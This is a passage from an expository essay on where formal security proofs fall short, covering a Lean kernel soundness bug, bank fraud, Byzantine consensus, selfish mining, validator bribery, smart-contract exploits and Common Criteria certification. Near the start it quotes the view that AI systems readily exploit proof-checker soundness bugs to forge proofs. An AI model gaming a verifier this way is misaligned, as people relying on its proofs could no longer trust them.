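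The forged proof came from a program that ran inside Lean during the project's build. Importing a stranger's Lean library can run such a program, so a malicious library could corrupt the proofs of a project that relies on it.

An honest mathematician would be very unlikely to trigger this bug, because finding two expressions with the same hash takes deliberate effort. The kernel could therefore have seemed reliable for years even though a determined cheat could easily exploit it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

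Knowing that people or AI systems might want to forge proofs is a good reason to check the kernel more thoroughly. But adding the missing check required only capability knowledge, because the kernel should reject a badly formed expression no matter who submits it.

### Banks that prepared for code-breakers

Knowledge of people mattered much more in the bank frauds that Ross Anderson investigated in the early 1990s. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) draws on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, and on statements from victims of cash machine fraud. The banks' systems had no formal proofs, but they did have a threat model, in which criminals would have the skills of a government code-breaking agency.

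Most of the actual thieves used much simpler methods. A bank clerk in Hastings issued a second card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank didn't believe the customer when she complained, and the thief was caught only because he confessed. Two other men stood in queues at cash machines, watched people type their PINs, and copied the account numbers from discarded receipts onto blank cards. Another bank had required two people to control unissued cards and PINs. When a manager abolished the rule to cut costs, losses rose tenfold.

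Anderson also found many technical weaknesses in the banks' encryption systems. Only two had led to losses, and both could just as well be called mistakes in how the banks had used the equipment.

Knowing what potential attackers could do would have revealed some of these dangers. An analyst who listed what each bank employee can do could find that a clerk can issue a second card. Needham and Schroeder had likewise left out dishonest insiders, which is why Lowe's attack worked.

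Other failures are harder to find this way. Each cash machine needed a secret key, which banks divided into two parts. Two officials were supposed to carry the parts to the machine and type them in separately, so that nobody had both. A valid proof could have shown that neither official could work out the key alone. In practice, branch managers were happy to give both parts to the maintenance engineer, because they didn't like standing around while he worked. Many older managers also thought that using a keyboard was beneath their dignity. The proof would have treated the two officials as separate, so it would not have covered an engineer who had both parts.

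Incentives also affected how hard banks tried to stop the thefts. US banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was lying. British banks generally insisted that their systems were never wrong, so their employees knew they were unlikely to be caught stealing. A cash machine with the same hardware and software could therefore face a greater threat from insiders in Britain than in the United States.

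Anderson concluded that designers should study what is likely to go wrong instead of what could go wrong. This seems too strong as general advice, since nobody thought Rowhammer was likely before it was discovered. But assuming that the attacker would be a brilliant code-breaker from outside the bank did nothing to stop the bank's own clerks.

### The cases side by side

The table shows which knowledge would have closed each gap. Several of these classifications are debatable, and all are easier to make in hindsight.

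| Case | What the proof covered | What went wrong | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | programs stay isolated if only writes change memory | frequent reads changed nearby cells | physical |
| KRACK | the key stays secret; encryption is safe if nonces don't repeat | installing the key again made nonces repeat | capability |
| Shim layers of distributed systems | the servers follow their protocols | wrong assumptions about networks, disks and memory limits | mostly capability |
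| IronFleet's specification | the servers behave like a single machine | it didn't require the server to ignore repeated requests | incentive (what users expect) |
| lean-zip | decompression reverses compression | a false file size crashed the program or overflowed memory | capability |
| libcrux, unverified code | other parts of the library | counters, byte order and missing checks | mostly capability |
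| libcrux, specifications and proofs | less than the documentation claimed | wrong formulas and unchecked proofs | none of the three |
| Lean's kernel | nothing about the kernel itself | it accepted a proof that 0 = 1 | capability |
| Bank fraud | no formal proof | dishonest insiders and careless procedures | incentive, and some capability |

### Failures that nobody reports as bugs

Capability knowledge appears most often in the table, but the table is a selection of published failures and isn't representative. Researchers found most of these failures by reading code, fuzzing programs or comparing a program with its specification. These methods are good at finding mistakes about interfaces, but they can't show how people will behave, such as a branch manager handing over a key to avoid standing around.

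People also rarely describe an attack on a person as the failure of a proof. If a criminal bribes an administrator of a verified system, the theorem is still true and the software has no bug. The company may handle the incident privately. Anderson complained that cryptographers, unlike aircraft engineers, got almost no public information about how their systems failed, because governments and banks kept their mistakes secret. Economic attacks on consensus and finance protocols can be just as hard to classify, since every program may do exactly what its specification requires.

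Apart from the bank frauds, most of these cases come from researchers who were looking for flaws. They are good evidence that mistakes about interfaces are common around verified systems, but they give little reason to think that mistakes about people are rare. Anderson's study is old and concerns unverified systems, but it is the only one here that started from actual thefts, and the one in which incentives mattered most.

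## When does a proof depend on what participants want?

A consensus protocol lets a group of computers agree on something, such as the order of payments, even if some of them fail or cheat. Blockchains use them to keep a shared record of who owns what without putting one company in charge. The participants who vote on the record, often called validators, may be strangers who would profit from falsifying it.

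In the Byzantine fault model, a faulty participant may do anything, including staying silent, sending nonsense or telling different participants different things. A proof in this model covers every reason for misbehaving, from a broken disk to a bribe, much as seL4's theorems cover every program. But no protocol works if everyone is faulty, so each proof has a fault threshold, the largest number or share of misbehaving participants under which its guarantee holds.

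### Four voters and one liar

Suppose at most $f$ of $n$ participants are faulty. Faulty participants may never reply, so the protocol can't wait for more than $n - f$ votes before making a decision. A quorum is a set of votes large enough to decide. If $n = 3f + 1$, a quorum has $2f + 1$ members, and any two quorums have at least

$$(2f+1) + (2f+1) - (3f+1) = f + 1$$

members in common. At most $f$ of these are faulty, so at least one is honest. An honest participant votes for only one option, so the two quorums can't have chosen different ones.

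With $n = 4$ and $f = 1$, a quorum is three votes. Suppose Alice and Carol vote for payment X, Bob votes for a conflicting payment Y, and Dave tells Alice that he chose X but tells Bob that he chose Y. Alice can count three votes for X, but Bob can count only two for Y, so nobody decides on Y.

Now suppose Carol lies too. She and Dave both tell Alice they chose X and tell Bob they chose Y. Alice counts three votes for X and Bob counts three for Y, so two honest participants reach opposite decisions. If X and Y spend the same coin, two shops could each hand over goods for it.

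A group of three can't tolerate even one liar in this way, because a quorum would have to be two votes, and two quorums might have only the liar in common.

We can prove all of this without knowing what the participants want, but the proof doesn't establish whether to expect one liar or two. If the faults are hardware failures, engineers can estimate the risk. For example, if each of the four computers has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, two or more will fail on the same day about once every 1,700 days. This estimate doesn't apply if one person can bribe both Carol and Dave, because their faults are no longer independent.

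Open networks also let one person pose as a thousand participants, so blockchains usually count computing power or money instead of participants. When they count money, the assumption is that cheats hold less than a third of the money at stake, which is partly a claim about who would want to buy a larger share.

### Planning for crashes or for lies

A weaker model allows participants to crash but not to send false messages. Three computers can then tolerate one crash, because any two majorities share a member and that member sends everyone the same information. The proofs for Verdi and IronFleet, two of the systems in which Fonseca and colleagues found bugs, assume this model, so they don't cover a server that an attacker has taken over.

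Bondarev, Ziborov and Yanovich (2026), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, survey more than 20 verified consensus protocols. They contrast Verdi's proof about the Raft protocol with the proof of PBFT, a well-known Byzantine protocol, in Velisarios, a framework that models malicious behaviour. A later proof covers AleoBFT, in which validators can join or leave with every block of transactions. It assumes that faulty validators hold less than a third of the stake in every committee. Only about 30% of the surveyed works address whether the protocol keeps making progress, and Bondarev and colleagues know of no tool that handles changing stakes, progress and economic incentives together.

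Newer protocols increasingly come with proofs from the start. *Beluga* (2025), which concerns how validators fetch blocks they have missed, includes a Lean proof of all its results that don't involve probability. Yu, Kokoris-Kogias and Sonnino (2026), in *Hydrozoan*, used Lean to check both the safety and the progress of a protocol that budgets separately for lies and crashes. To tolerate $f$ liars and $c$ crashes, it needs

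$$n = 3f + c + 2p + 1$$

validators, where $p$ is the number of faults under which it can still take a faster route to a decision. Tolerating another liar costs three validators, while tolerating another crash costs one. A committee of 50 could plan for 11 liars and no crashes, or for 2 liars and 13 crashes. The second choice also allows a larger $p$, 15 instead of 8, but the guarantee no longer applies if three validators lie.

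The proof covers both choices, so it can't help anyone decide between them. Yu and colleagues cite the record of Sui, a blockchain that bugs have halted five times but that has no publicly recorded case of a validator endorsing two conflicting blocks. This record is good evidence that crashes are common, but weaker evidence that validators won't lie, because perhaps nobody has yet offered them enough money to do so.

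### Miners who hide their blocks

Bitcoin's participants, called miners, compete to solve computational puzzles. The winner adds a block of transactions to the chain and collects a reward. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. Miners are supposed to publish new blocks immediately and build on the longest chain.

Bitcoin's security depends on miners with a majority of the computing power following these rules. This assumption seemed safe until *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a minority could earn more than its fair share by breaking the rules, using a strategy called selfish mining. Suppose the chain has 100 blocks and a group of miners, called a pool, finds block 101.

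1. The pool keeps the block secret and starts looking for block 102. Everyone else is still looking for block 101.
2. If the others find their own block 101 next, the pool immediately publishes its version. The chains tie, and whichever one gets the next block wins.
3. If the pool finds block 102 first, it keeps that secret too. When the others publish a block 101, the pool publishes both of its blocks. Its chain is longer, so everyone switches to it and the others' work is wasted.

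Let $\alpha$ be the pool's share of the computing power, and $\gamma$ the share of other miners who build on the pool's block in a tie. The pool's share of the rewards is then

$$R = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)^2\bigl(4\alpha + \gamma(1-2\alpha)\bigr) - \alpha^3}{1 - \alpha\bigl(1 + (2-\alpha)\alpha\bigr)} .$$

If no other miner builds on the pool's block in a tie ($\gamma = 0$), a pool with 40% of the mining power gets about 48% of the rewards, but one with 25% gets less than 20%. The break-even point is a third of the mining power. It falls to a quarter if half the other miners build on the pool's block, and almost to zero if nearly all of them do. Eyal and Sirer proposed a protocol change that would set the break-even point at a quarter.

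They also argued that miners would join a profitable selfish pool until it had a majority. A theorem that assumes an honest majority would then be vacuous, meaning that it would still be true but its assumptions would exclude the cases it was meant to cover. However, Lee and Kim (2025) note in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* that large-scale selfish mining has rarely been documented on a live network.

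The interface shows that a miner can delay publishing a block. Explaining why a miner would do so requires knowing what miners want, and the explanation depends on how their goal is described. *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* (2020) considers miners who care about the total number of rewards they collect, in a version of Bitcoin whose puzzles never change in difficulty. Even a coalition of all but one of the participants then gains very little by breaking the rules. Eyal and Sirer instead measured the pool's share of the rewards. Both results are correct, because a selfish pool wastes some of its own blocks as well as other people's. It collects more in total only after the network makes the puzzles easier in response to the chain's slower growth.

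### An attack that didn't pay

In August 2025, a blockchain project called Qubic launched a mining campaign against Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, advertising it as a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. Lee and Kim reconstructed the campaign from public blocks, Qubic's instructions to its miners, and data collected by Monero users. Qubic never held a sustained majority. Its estimated share of the computing power averaged 23.38% over the whole campaign, and 28.33% during ten periods when it seemed to be mining selfishly.

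Other miners almost never built on Qubic's block in a tie, so the formula predicts that 28.33% of the power would earn 24.56% of the rewards. Qubic earned 25.75%, slightly more than predicted but less than honest mining would have earned. It did better in the gaps between these periods, when Monero's puzzles had become easier. Over the periods and gaps together, it collected 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 Lee and Kim would expect from honest mining.

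A model in which miners want only block rewards would therefore have predicted that Qubic wouldn't attack. But Qubic had its own token to promote, and it reported using the proceeds of its Monero mining to buy that token back. Lee and Kim also consider a "Goldfinger attack", in which the attacker gains by weakening the target currency. Prices give this explanation little support, since Monero fell by 1.0% between 1 August and 17 October while Qubic's token fell by 43.2%. Qubic may have wanted publicity or may have miscalculated. Either way, Monero's other miners lost blocks to an attacker that a proof about profit-seeking miners could have ruled out.

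### Putting motives into the theorem

The BAR model divides participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational ones. Under the definitions in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024), altruistic participants always follow the protocol, rational ones deviate if this increases their payoff, and Byzantine ones may do anything.

This can make a protocol look much stronger. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) describes a result by Ranchal-Pedrosa and colleagues for $k$ rational and $t$ Byzantine participants, which requires

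$$n > \max\left(\tfrac{3}{2}k + 3t,\; 2(k+t)\right).$$

Nine participants can therefore include one Byzantine and three rational members, whereas the ordinary threshold would allow only two faulty members. But the result depends on an estimate of how much a rational participant could gain by causing a disagreement. If someone offers the three rational members more than the estimate, they should be counted as Byzantine.

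Researchers also disagree about what a rational participant is likely to want. In early work on the BAR model, rational participants wanted the protocol to succeed but tried to avoid using their own resources to run it. *Building Regular Registers with Rational Malicious Servers and Anonymous Clients* (2017) considers servers that benefit when the protocol fails. These rational adversaries break the rules only when they gain from it, but a reward for good service may not be enough to keep them honest.

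Rational protocol design, which Garay and colleagues introduced, treats security as a game. The designer chooses a protocol, and the attacker then chooses a strategy for breaking it. The attacker earns something for each broken guarantee and pays for each participant they corrupt. The protocol is secure if, for every feasible strategy $A$,

$$\text{gain}(A) - \text{cost}(A) \le 0 .$$

According to *Majority is Not Required* (2023), an extension of this framework to Bitcoin left transaction values out of the attacker's gain. It therefore couldn't account for someone who attacks to spend the same \$10 million twice. Later work included such payoffs and found that merchants could remove the incentive for this attack by waiting for more blocks before accepting a payment.

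A prover with no knowledge of minds could solve these games if given the payoffs, but it could not work out the payoffs itself. People may not be able to supply them either. *Parallel Proof-of-Work with Concrete Bounds* (2022) makes no claim that its protocol gives everyone a reason to follow the rules, because rewards outside the system can change how people behave inside it. Qubic's token is one such reward.

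### Proving who cheated

Some blockchains require validators to lock up a deposit, which they lose if someone proves that they cheated. Buterin and Griffith designed such a voting system for Ethereum in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017). It divides the chain into numbered checkpoints, and validators vote for links from an earlier checkpoint to a later one. A link succeeds if validators with at least two-thirds of the deposits vote for it. A checkpoint is justified if successful links connect it to the start of the chain, and final if it is justified and a successful link connects it to the next checkpoint.

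Validators must obey two rules:

1. Never cast two different votes for targets with the same number.
2. Never cast a vote that spans another of your votes, such as one from 4 to 7 and another from 5 to 6.

Suppose checkpoint 5 is final on one branch, so a link from 5 to 6 has succeeded there, and checkpoint 9 is final on a conflicting branch. The successful links leading to the second checkpoint had to get past 5 and 6. If one of them stopped at 5 or 6, two sets of validators, each with at least two-thirds of the deposits, voted for different targets with the same number. The sets overlap by at least

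$$\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} - 1 = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

and everyone in the overlap broke rule 1. If the links skipped both numbers, one of them spanned the link from 5 to 6, and the same calculation shows that validators with at least a third of the deposits broke rule 2. Votes carry signatures, so anyone who has both votes can prove who cheated.

This guarantee, called accountable safety, means that if two conflicting blocks become final, validators with at least a third of the stake can be identified and penalised. Unlike the theorem about four voters, it doesn't assume that most participants are honest. The theorem still holds, and the evidence is still available, even if all of them cheat.

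The company Runtime Verification checked the proof for Casper in the proof assistant Coq. Konnov, Kukovec and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied a proposed successor to Casper that would finalise blocks within three time slots, compared with 64 to 95 in current Ethereum. They checked every case with up to 7 checkpoints and 24 votes and found no violation of accountable safety. When they deliberately added bugs to the specification, their tools quickly found violations, which suggests the check was meaningful. The check doesn't prove the property for larger systems.

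### How much would a bribe cost?

Suppose 300 validators have each deposited \$1 million. An attacker wants to finalise two conflicting blocks, each of which needs 200 votes. The attacker bribes 100 validators to vote for both blocks and delays messages so that half of the 200 honest validators see only the first block and half see only the second.

Let $D$ be a validator's deposit, $q$ the chance of losing it, and $e$ the future income that a cheat gives up. If validators care only about money, the total bribe must exceed

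$$100\,(qD + e) .$$

If cheats always lose their deposits and $e$ is \$50,000, the attack costs at least \$105 million, so it isn't worthwhile for someone who hopes to steal \$40 million from an exchange. Without deposits, the attack would cost only \$5 million.

If cheats have only a 10% chance of losing their deposits ($q = 0.1$), the cost falls to \$15 million, and the same theft becomes profitable. Cheats could escape the penalty by withdrawing their deposits before the evidence arrives, so Buterin and Griffith proposed holding deposits for about four months after a validator leaves. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) shows that penalties can add economic security if messages arrive within a known time, but not if the network can be unreliable for an unlimited period.

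The calculation also assumes that the people who cheat own the deposits. A thief who steals 100 validators' keys can sign both votes, and the owners lose their deposits. Someone who bets on the currency's price falling might gain much more than the \$40 million from the exchange.

An attacker may not need anyone to break the rules. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, built three schemes for bribing Ethereum validators. The schemes use smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money, so the briber and the validators don't have to trust each other. One scheme buys votes for a fork, another auctions off influence over Ethereum's source of random numbers, and the third pays validators to leave. If an attacker owns 90 of the 300 validators and pays 30 others to leave, its share rises from 30%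 to a third. Those 30 validators have only done what the protocol allows, so accountable safety provides no grounds for penalising them.

### A solvent pool that attackers could drain

Smart contracts are good candidates for verification because they are often short and a mistake can lose large sums of money within minutes. Balancer is an exchange built from these contracts. Each of its pools holds several kinds of token, and traders swap one kind for another at a price the contract calculates. People who deposit tokens in a pool receive shares in it.

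In 2022, the verification company Certora examined a group of pools in Balancer's second version. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) describes two properties that it proved:

- Users' shares never add up to more than the pool's recorded total.
- Nobody can create new shares without adding to the pool's assets.

On 3 November 2025, attackers drained pools of this kind. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports a loss of more than \$100 million across nine blockchain networks, and Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reports an estimate of about \$128 million.

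The flaw was in how the contract rounded numbers. When a trader asked for a certain amount of a token, the contract multiplied the amount by a conversion factor and rounded down, so it charged the trader slightly too little. The developers acknowledged this in a code comment and wrote that the effect should be minimal. Suppose the factor is 1.058. If someone takes 17 billion of a token's smallest units, rounding loses less than one unit. If they take 17 units, the exact answer is 17.986, but the contract uses 17 and undercharges by about 5%.

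The attackers made these tiny amounts matter by first taking out most of the pool's tokens. Balancer let a trader owe the pool shares temporarily, so the attackers could do this with shares they didn't yet have. Each rounding error was then large compared with what remained. The errors lowered the calculated value of the pool, and with it the price of a share, so the attackers could settle their debt cheaply and keep the difference.

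The economic assumption that failed was that rounding errors would stay too small to be worth exploiting. Certora's theorems didn't cover this assumption, because they constrained the pool's totals, not what a trader could gain from a series of swaps. Certora names two other properties that would have caught the bug. Swapping one token for another and back should never leave a trader with more than they started with, and no operation should reduce the value of a share. Certora also says that simplifying the pool's arithmetic made the proofs easier but could hide small rounding errors.

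Most of the missing knowledge was about what the interface permits, rather than about attackers. An ordinary trader would have no reason to empty a pool and then trade 17 units at a time, but a prover could check the property about swapping back and forth without a model of an attacker. The specification would only need to state that traders must not profit from such round trips.

### Good contracts and bad collateral

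Aave, a lending service built from smart contracts, had a different problem in April 2026. Certora (2022) had verified a set of fixes to Aave's main contracts and reported two issues. Aave lets people borrow against tokens, including rsETH, which represents deposits of ether, Ethereum's currency. Kelp, the company behind rsETH, also ran a bridge that held rsETH on Ethereum to back copies on other blockchains.

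The bridge released tokens when it accepted a message from another blockchain that someone had given up the same number of copies there. It accepted a message if one designated verifier approved it. On 18 April, that verifier approved a forged message, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH to an attacker. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), the attacker deposited 89,567 of these with Aave as collateral and borrowed about \$193 million.

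Aave reports that its contracts worked as designed throughout, but rsETH might no longer have been worth the value the contracts used for it. Some borrowers had borrowed up to 95% of their collateral's value. If collateral worth \$100 falls by 15%, it can't cover a \$95 loan, and lenders lose \$10. Aave estimated its total losses at \$123.7 million if Kelp spread the shortfall across all rsETH, or \$230.1 million if only the copies on other blockchains lost value.

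A specification can at least state such an assumption openly. *Formal Verification of Aave V3 Liquidation Boundaries*, a post on Aave's forum, uses an automated solver to calculate how far a price would have to fall before bad debt became possible. The result doesn't depend on how likely such a fall is, so someone still has to judge the likelihood. For rsETH, this meant knowing that one dishonest or compromised verifier could cause the fall.

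Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. \$292M Left Anyway* (2026) argues that a formal model of the whole bridge would have included the verifier as a component that might fail. The company sells such models, but the point is sound. With one verifier, the fault threshold is zero, and anyone who wrote that down would probably have asked for more verifiers. Requiring several verifiers to agree would have made this attack harder, but attackers can also deceive several people. Earlier that month, another finance service, Drift, lost \$285 million after attackers spent weeks manipulating the people whose joint signatures protected its funds.

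## How do security certifiers write down threats?

Lenders on Aave bore a risk from one verifier on another company's bridge, and probably few of them knew about it. People who buy smart cards or operating systems also rarely see the reasoning behind a claim that a product is secure. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, manufacturers must write this reasoning down. A laboratory then examines the product, and a government body decides whether to certify it.

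The main document is the security target, which covers one product. A protection profile is a template for a class of products. The *IDMotion V2 Virtual Machine Security Target* (2018), for software on a smart card, follows the usual order. It first lists the assets to protect, the threats to them, the policies that the owner's organisation imposes, and assumptions about the product's environment. It then states objectives for the product and for its environment. Functional requirements follow, specifying what the product must do, along with assurance requirements, which specify the evidence that it does so. The standard groups assurance requirements into seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7.

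### From a threat to a rule

A separation kernel divides a computer into partitions and controls the flow of information between them. The U.S. Government's Separation Kernel Protection Profile (2007) lists 15 threats to such kernels. Only four mention a malicious program. Others include an administrator's mistakes, tampering during delivery, and inadequate testing.

T.UNAUTHORIZED_ACCESS is the threat that a program may gain access to something the security policy doesn't let it use. Like seL4's theorems, it covers any program. The matching objective, O.ACCESS, is that programs gain only authorised access. Two functional requirements make this precise. FDP_IFC.2 requires the kernel to control every operation that moves information between a program and a resource, and FDP_IFF.1 gives the rule the kernel must apply.

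In the more detailed version of the rule, an administrator fills in two tables. One states which partitions may read from or write to which others, and the other does the same for individual programs and resources. Each entry is "allow", "deny" or blank. For a flow of information $f$, let $P(f)$ be the entry in the partition table and $S(f)$ the entry in the finer table. The kernel may permit an operation $a$ only if

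$$\forall f \in \text{flows}(a):\quad S(f) = \text{allow} \;\vee\; \bigl(S(f) = \text{blank} \wedge P(f) = \text{allow}\bigr).$$

Suppose the camera software tries to write to a recorder's buffer in another partition, and the partition table allows it. The kernel permits the write if the finer table is blank and refuses it if that table has "deny". It also refuses if both tables are blank. An operation that causes several flows needs permission for all of them.

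As with seL4, someone still has to choose sensible access rights. The profile excludes judging the tables from the evaluation, so the kernel remains certified even if an administrator lets the camera write to the flight controls.

### Trusted people and locked rooms

The profile also lists five assumptions. Two of them are that the kernel has physical protection suited to the value of the data, and that anyone whose work could affect the kernel's security is trustworthy enough for data of that value. The bank clerk in Hastings who issued a second card for a customer's account was a trusted individual in this sense. A certificate based on the profile wouldn't have covered the theft, but the bank could at least have read in the profile that it was relying on its clerks.

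A third assumption concerns covert channels, which let programs communicate in ways the policy forbids, for instance by timing. The profile requires the US National Security Agency (NSA) to analyse these channels. If some remain, the profile assumes that the programs running on the kernel are trustworthy enough to outweigh the risk that they will use those channels. seL4's confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, but the profile makes the remaining risk a condition on which programs the owner may install.

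These assumptions require knowledge of people's incentives. How carefully to vet an administrator depends on what someone might pay for the data, not on the kernel's design.

### How hard is an attack?

Evaluators also have to decide which attacks count. The current manual, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), scores each attack by five factors: the time it takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity, and equipment. The total is the attack potential needed to carry it out.

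The manual works through an example in which users choose a PIN of four to six digits. All the digits must differ, and runs such as 3456 aren't allowed. The evaluator assumes the worst case for length, four digits, which leaves

$$10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 - 14 = 5026$$

possible PINs. A terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but its count of failures resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, and on average needs half the possibilities:

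$$\frac{2513}{60} \approx 42 \text{ hours}.$$

The table shows how this attack scores, next to an invented attack that extracts a key from a chip.

| Factor | Guessing the PIN | Extracting the key |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 42 hours: 1 | six weeks: 7 |
| Expertise | none: 0 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | shared under a confidentiality agreement: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | a few hours with the chip: 1 |
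| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | 1 | 21 |

A product fails even the lowest level of vulnerability assessment if an attack scoring 9 or less succeeds. At the highest level, AVA_VAN.5, every successful attack must score at least 25. The chip would therefore fail at that level but could pass at the next one down, where successful attacks need only score 20 or more. According to the manual, its numbers are "not mathematically proven" and evaluators may need to adjust them.

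The figure of 42 hours is based on the assumption that all four-digit PINs are equally likely, although the manual says that patterns of human usage matter. The system's guidance tells users to avoid dates of birth, but some will ignore it. Only 28 of the years from 1950 to 1999 have four different digits, so an attacker could try every permitted year of birth in about half an hour. For a user who chose one of those years, the attack would score 0 instead of 1. The lower score makes no difference here because the system had already failed, but it could matter for a system near a boundary.

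### Where did the motive go?

The Common Criteria methodology defines attack potential as a function of "expertise, resources and motivation", but its scoring table has no row for motivation. Motivation instead affects the pass mark, because a developer who expects determined attackers should choose a higher level. A protection profile may also describe the attackers' motivation explicitly. The manual doesn't convert motivation into a probability of attack, which it describes as difficult except at the extremes, partly because people value the same asset differently.

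This division mostly makes sense, since the effort needed to extract a key doesn't depend on why someone wants it. But the score also doesn't reflect whether the key opens one travel card or a million. Slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, describe the scaling of attacks as catastrophic and say that remote attacks are of much greater interest than physical ones. Smart-card evaluators partly deal with this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its later use.

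A prover with enough physics but no model of human minds could plausibly estimate the time and equipment needed for many attacks. The row for knowledge of the product, however, depends on how people behave. An attack gets 11 points if it needs information that only a few closely controlled individuals have, but it is much easier than that score suggests if one of them would sell the information for a modest bribe.

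### A profile that lasted four years

In 2008, INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system used in aircraft, became the first to pass an evaluation at the US government's "high robustness" level. According to Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008), the laboratory began examining its source code in 2005. It found that the system met the separation-kernel profile but didn't match any of the seven standard levels. sec-certs' *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* lists the profile itself at EAL6, the first level at which the standard requires a formal model of the security policy.

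The profile also required the NSA to attack the product. NSA testers had to show that the kernel could resist an attacker with high attack potential, so a formal model alone wasn't enough.

The US scheme archived the profile in September 2011, little more than four years after certifying it. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* reports that evaluations under the profile had revealed "a number of difficulties", including with maintaining assurance after certification. Avionics International's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) quotes another explanation from a spokesman for SYSGO, a competing manufacturer, who said that the US scheme considered protection profiles inadequate at EAL5 and above, partly because of the importance of the deployment environment. SYSGO had a commercial reason to play down a rival's certificate, but the explanation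 fits the profile's assumptions, which suit a kernel in a guarded building with carefully chosen staff and would not hold for the same kernel in a captured drone.

### The firewall inside a SIM card

Smart cards provide better-documented examples of proof at the top levels. A SIM card may run small programs, called applets, from several companies, and a bank doesn't want the mobile operator's applet to read its data. Java Card, a version of Java for such cards, has a firewall to keep applets apart.

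*About the world-first smart card certificate with EAL7 formal assurances* (Chetali and Nguyen, 2008) describes how the manufacturer Gemalto verified this firewall. The security objective was that applets should share data only in controlled ways. A functional requirement, FDP_ACF.1, specified how the card should decide each request for access. Gemalto's team modelled this behaviour in the proof assistant Coq and translated the objective into theorems about confidentiality and integrity. The model and proofs took more than 117,000 lines, for about 20,000 lines of C code.

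The product as a whole was certified at EAL4 with some stronger requirements. Only the evidence about the design and development of the card's Java system reached EAL7, though people often describe this as an EAL7 certification. The proofs did not extend to the C code. Engineers compared the code with the model by careful review, and Chetali and Nguyen note that the Common Criteria set no requirement for this step. Chetali and Nguyen found the informal tasks the most complex.

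The theorems also depended on another program, the bytecode verifier. Nguyen announced that they ensured the safe execution of any "bytecode-verified" applet. The verifier checks an applet before it runs, for example to make sure it doesn't treat an ordinary number as the address of an object. In 2015, according to Thales' *No code checker can't be broken*, two researchers exposed a critical vulnerability in the Java Card verifier. An applet that gets past a faulty verifier can do things that a theorem about properly verified applets doesn't cover.

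Later evaluations have narrowed the gap between proof and code. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2013) gave a full EAL7 certificate to a virtual machine that isolates applications on a card running MULTOS, a rival to Java Card. The certificate covered only the virtual machine, and the rest of the card was certified separately. ANSSI (2023) certified a Java Card virtual machine by Thales at EAL7 and issued a new report on it in February 2026 (ANSSI, 2026).

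*Retrospective on Formal Verification of a JavaCard Virtual Machine with Frama-C* (Djoudi and Kosmatov, 2024) explains how Thales now proves properties of the C code itself. Engineers write about 40,000 lines of annotations, and a tool generates about 700,000 more from 50 general security properties. Automatic provers handle about 99% of the roughly 80,000 resulting proof tasks.

Their slides give a simplified example of an instruction that stores a reference in an array. The proof shows that the instruction can't corrupt the headers that describe each object on the card. A line above the code states that the reference is either valid or empty, and marks this as admitted without proof because the bytecode verifier should already have checked it. Someone who learns of a bug in the verifier can search the code for such lines and see which proofs it affects, whereas the ARM model's omission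 of a clock leaves no line to search for.

### New rules in Europe

The latest version of the standard, CC:2022, has largely replaced version 3.1. According to atsec (2024), a testing laboratory, certifiers stopped accepting most new evaluations under the old version in June 2024, and the last exception ends on 31 December 2026. ISO/IEC (2022), the same standard under another name, distinguishes two approaches. In an attack-based evaluation, the laboratory looks for attacks up to a chosen strength. In a specification-based evaluation, it mainly performs checks that a profile lists in advance, so more depends on whether the profile's writers foresaw the right threats.

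The European Union now has its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, called EUCC. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) scores attacks by much the same factors, plus the number of device samples the attacker needs. Thales has an EUCC certificate for a tachograph card, which helps to record lorry drivers' speeds and hours. Cardholders may want to falsify these records, so the card has to resist its own users.

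These certificates are mostly for specialised products, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It came into force in December 2024 and will apply in full from December 2027. Authorities will presume that a product complies if it follows the relevant official standard, and one of the 41 planned standards covers operating systems.

June Andronick, who heads Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, reports in an abstract for the 2026 seL4 summit that the draft of this standard originally didn't mention formal verification. Andronick proposed adding proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as ways to reduce security risks. The drafters have accepted all three, though the standard isn't final. seL4 has proofs of these kinds on some platforms, so Andronick's organisations stand to benefit.

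Andronick objected that the earlier draft would effectively have penalised verified products, because a verified kernel would still have needed weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors or an implementation in a memory-safe language. The objection is fair for code whose proof already rules out memory errors, but less convincing for the product's unverified parts, such as seL4's boot code, where a scan could still find them.

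### Does certification reward paperwork?

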